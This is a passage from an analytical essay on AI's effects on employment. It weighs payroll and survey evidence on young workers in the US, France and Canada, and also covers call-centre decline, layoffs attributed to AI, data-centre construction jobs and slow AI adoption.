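Smith also reports that the number of Americans working as translators is about the same as in 2022, even though machine translation has improved. If AI lets a translator handle 50 per cent more text, a steady number of translators could mean that customers are buying 50 per cent more translation. But the number would also hold steady for a while if translators had less work and lower rates and had not yet left the trade. In the 1820s, the number of handloom weavers held steady while their weekly pay fell by about a quarter.

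Radiologists are in greater demand than ever, according to Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that AI would soon displace them. This shows that AI has not replaced radiologists, but it is weaker evidence that cheaper scans have created jobs for them, because the ageing population could also explain the demand. Cotton mills similarly kept hiring after 1860 mainly because they had more customers.

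### Young workers in the United States

Totals can hide large changes for people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations in five groups by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks.

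Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022 there are now 89, and there would be 110 if employment in these jobs had grown as fast as in the rest. The headline figure of 19 per cent is the difference between 89 and 110 as a share of 110, not the share of young workers in exposed jobs who lost them.

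Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

The gap among young workers comes from employers hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. When telephone exchanges switched to dials, by contrast, the women already in the job fared worst, while newcomers found other work.

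Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether employment varies with how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations differ) more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 8 to 10 percentage points less. Working with the model had no clear link to young people's employment, but was associated with gains of 1 to 2 points for workers over 40.

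One would expect this pattern if AI substitutes for some workers and complements others in the same occupations. It only partly supports the direct case, because the payroll records contain no prices or sales. Employers may need fewer beginners because customers have not bought enough extra output, or because AI now does the tasks beginners used to do.

Base pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI, for young or older workers. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut base pay, so a fall in demand for workers may reduce hiring long before it affects pay.

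### How much of the gap comes from AI

Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed group, at firms with records back to 2018.

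| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, though the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rises that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't explain the gap either. The gap is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms.

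Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Controlling for it halves the gap, and controlling for all three factors leaves 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. These explanations can't be separated with this data, because exposed jobs and graduate jobs are largely the same.

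The timing is ambiguous too. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points in the first months of the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, which had been undone by late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped there.

A single cut in hiring could still have produced much of the later decline. If employers had permanently reduced their hiring of young people at the start of 2023, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs would have kept falling until about 2027, when the last of those hired before the cut turned 26. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent in June 2026, so it has not grown faster as AI has improved.

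The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. The two sources show very similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, both above 20 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey during this period, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

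There is therefore good evidence that young people have lost ground in private-sector office work. The evidence on how much of this is due to AI is weaker, and a loss of 19 per cent across the whole economy looks unlikely.

### Young workers in other countries

Researchers at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern in more than 1,500 French occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they had a language model rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, then tracked permanent contracts in official records. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed. The table shows the changes for people aged 21 to 29 between November 2022 and March 2026.

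| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Departures from permanent jobs | −23% | −6% |

The fall in hiring amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people in the most exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that the difference between exposed and other occupations shrinks with age, as in the American data.

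A fall in departures has offset much of the fall in hiring. Suppose both groups of occupations had started with 100 hires and 100 departures a year. The most exposed would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of 5 workers, and the least exposed would have a net loss of 1.5. The most exposed group would have about 20 fewer hires than the least exposed, but would lose only 3.5 more workers overall. Companies may be hiring less because fewer people leave, or people may be staying because they see few openings elsewhere.

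Banque de France's *Generative AI* also reports that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. So the French evidence, like the American, suggests that exposed jobs have become harder to enter, but does not show a fall in the number of people who hold them.

Canada's figures are more reassuring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, finds that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but people in those occupations leave or lose their jobs about as often as others. The bank dates the change from 2019, so part of it may have come before ChatGPT.

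Young Canadians have also had trouble in jobs where language models can do little. *The Weakest Link* finds that vacancies fell most sharply in the entry-level jobs where young people are concentrated, such as cashier and shelf stocker. It attributes part of the fall to faster productivity growth in the industries that employ them. That part is an example of the direct case in which demand grows too little to offset the labour saved, but the causes were not generative AI. High youth unemployment is therefore poor evidence about AI unless the lost jobs are in exposed occupations.

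In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that the decline is clearest among software developers and customer service staff. Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Noahpinion quotes, finds that most employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbots and that workers have typically moved to new tasks without losing their jobs. The Danish result is consistent with the others if the main effect is on people whom employers never hired.

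### Call centres

Call centres are the clearest case of an exposed industry that has started to shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in only eight quarters since 2009, all in the past two years, and the latest fall is the steepest.

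The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. A general economic slowdown would have affected both, so it can't easily explain the difference. Revelio compiles its figures largely from online professional profiles, which may miss many call-centre workers.

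These losses fit the direct case with inelastic demand. Few people call their bank more often because the bank can answer more cheaply, so when AI handles some of the calls, few additional calls replace the work that staff lose.

Most people who left call centres have not moved to better jobs. Among people in middle-income countries who changed jobs, only 10.8 per cent went into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half moved to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so some of these workers may have to move again, as we would expect if AI is a general substitute.

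Some countries still report growth. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time workers in Philippine contact centres and related services, up about 4 per cent. *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that South Africa added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018. Both figures come from industry bodies and cover more than call centres.

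Fortune (2026) examined whether the growth of offshore call centres was a Jevons effect. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that AI lowers language barriers, which makes it easier to trade labour across countries. An early AI tool that translated eBay listings had already raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky offered the simpler explanation that AI may not yet be good enough to replace the workers.

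If Harrington is right, AI complements call-centre workers in Manila partly by helping them replace workers in richer countries. That can create jobs in the Philippines while the world total falls. Even the job gains in the Philippines may be slowing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while employment growth slows, as happens in the direct case when productivity begins to catch up with demand.

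### Layoffs blamed on AI

Large companies have blamed AI for some much-publicised job cuts, but Narayanan and Kapoor looked into several and found other causes. The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026 and attributed them to AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor demanded savings.

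Companies mention AI far less often in official filings than in press releases. In March 2025 New York became the first American state to ask companies whether AI had contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had said yes. Its layoffs affected 46 of the about 25,000 people covered by all the filings, or 0.2 per cent. This figure is probably too low, because companies may prefer not to admit on an official form that they replaced people with AI. But some of the same companies readily tell investors about AI, which makes their public statements hard to trust as well.

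Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide. Of these, 21 per cent said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 per cent said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

Job cuts made in anticipation of productivity gains from AI fit neither the direct case nor the complement case, because the gains haven't happened yet. Employers may hire again if the gains don't arrive, or they may have predicted the gains correctly and just made the cuts early.

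### Building data centres

AI runs in data centres, and companies need people to build, wire and cool them. This work complements AI, because a data centre needs electricians just as a solar roof needs installers.

According to figures from The Economist, quoted by Noahpinion, five American industries involved in data-centre work, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, have added about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than wider trends would suggest. LinkedIn puts the number of American data-centre jobs created between 2023 and 2025 at nearly half a million. The totals overlap, so adding them together would count some jobs twice.

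Pay has also risen. In the year to June 2026, average hourly earnings rose by more than 13 per cent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8 per cent among electrical contractors. Advertised wages for installation and maintenance jobs at data centres are about 40 per cent higher than for similar work elsewhere. Some of the extra demand has led to higher pay, as in the example of the scarce solar installers.

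Not all of this is due to AI, because electrical-equipment makers also supply power companies and factories. One can't tell from a rise in average earnings whether each worker earns more or whether firms are using more overtime and more highly skilled staff.

Most of the building jobs will last only as long as companies keep starting new sites. As an invented example, suppose each data centre needs 1,000 builders for two years and then 100 technicians for as long as it runs, and companies start ten a year. In the fifth year, 20,000 builders work on the latest twenty sites, and 3,000 technicians work at the thirty finished ones. If companies then stop starting new sites, all 20,000 building jobs end within two years, while the number of technicians rises to 5,000 and stays there.

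The lasting jobs are in operating and maintaining data centres. LinkedIn finds that technicians and engineers are among their most common recent hires. Replacing worn-out or outdated chips will also provide some regular installation work. But electrical contracting, where employment and pay have risen, depends heavily on new construction, so some of those gains are likely to be temporary.

An electrician who loses data-centre work can usually do other electrical work, so the end of the boom need not cause long unemployment. It would probably lower electricians' pay, since the extra demand raised it. The boom is also concentrated in certain places. Insee finds that digital investment has driven growth much more in the United States than in France.

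### Deploying AI and preparing its data

AI has also created office jobs. Data annotators label training data and judge models' answers. "Forward-deployed" engineers adapt a model to a customer's business, and heads of AI decide how a company should use AI. The Economist cites LinkedIn figures showing that advertisements for heads of AI, and for AI directors and engineers, have roughly doubled since 2023–24.

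These jobs still make up only about 1 per cent of professional jobs, according to preliminary research by Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute. Doubling their number therefore adds little to total employment.

Some of these jobs will probably last longer than others. A company that keeps changing its software will need people for years to connect AI to it, though AI may take over some of that work too. Annotators are less secure, because their judgments help train models that may later need fewer annotators.

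Surveys of employers suggest that AI adds tasks about as often as it removes them. The US Census Bureau asked firms that use AI how it had changed their workers' tasks. In the results Smith quotes, 44 per cent said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did, 10 per cent said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. But these are shares of firms, so total human work could still fall if large firms mostly removed tasks and small ones mostly added them.

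### The favourable reading of the totals

The Economist and Smith both concluded in September 2026 that AI has so far been good for American employment. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) summarises The Economist's estimate that AI has created about a million jobs in the United States. The magazine compares this with roughly 200,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since mid-2023. In its view, the new jobs also more than make up for weaker hiring in back offices.

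Two of its figures add up to roughly that million: 320,000 extra jobs in the five data-centre industries, and about 730,000 jobs above trend among engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists. If these make up most of the estimate, more than two-thirds of it is professional jobs, many of which may have been added for other reasons.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose an occupation employs 5 million people at the start and grows by 4 per cent a year for three years. It has gained about 320,000 extra jobs if its normal growth was 2 per cent a year, but only about 160,000 if it was 3 per cent. Normal growth is hard to estimate for the period just after a pandemic.

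Smith's case rests more on total employment. The share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is close to a record, even though tariffs and the war with Iran should have reduced it. Smith thinks AI may have offset their effect. The data-centre boom supports this explanation, but it also makes the totals less reassuring. Construction spending can hide job losses elsewhere while it lasts, and the jobs it creates are of little immediate use to a graduate who can't find office work.

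Job losses among young workers would be too small to see in total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall in their employment, the shortfall would equal only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

Smith also cites two studies that find no harm. Hartley and colleagues found no link between exposure to AI and losing a job. But where AI reduces hiring, the people affected may never have had an exposed job to lose. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens found that companies that adopt more AI tend to hire more people, including beginners. However, growing companies tend to buy more of everything, including AI, and may take work from competitors.

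### Slow adoption and weaker models

Small effects on employment are unsurprising if most companies have barely changed how they work. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees and found that 67 per cent used generative AI at the start of 2026. Of those, 31 per cent, or about a fifth of all the firms surveyed, had already seen productivity gains. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90 per cent of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

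The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that it is too early to measure AI's total effect on jobs. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, quoted in Language Log's *AI*, found no discernible disruption to the American labour market by October 2025. They pointed out that computers took nearly a decade to become common in offices, and longer to change how offices worked.

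Slow adoption makes the good news less informative, but it also casts doubt on the bad news. If few companies had gained much from AI by 2025, AI is less likely to have already caused most of a 15 per cent shortfall among young workers. Employers may have cut hiring in expectation of AI, or something else may have caused much of the gap.

The models were also much weaker for most of the period. Employment data that start in November 2022 include more than two years when AI mostly answered questions and suggested lines of code. Heavy use of AI to carry out whole tasks is more recent. At the software company where pull requests doubled, for example, spending on AI rose steeply only in the last year of the ADP data.
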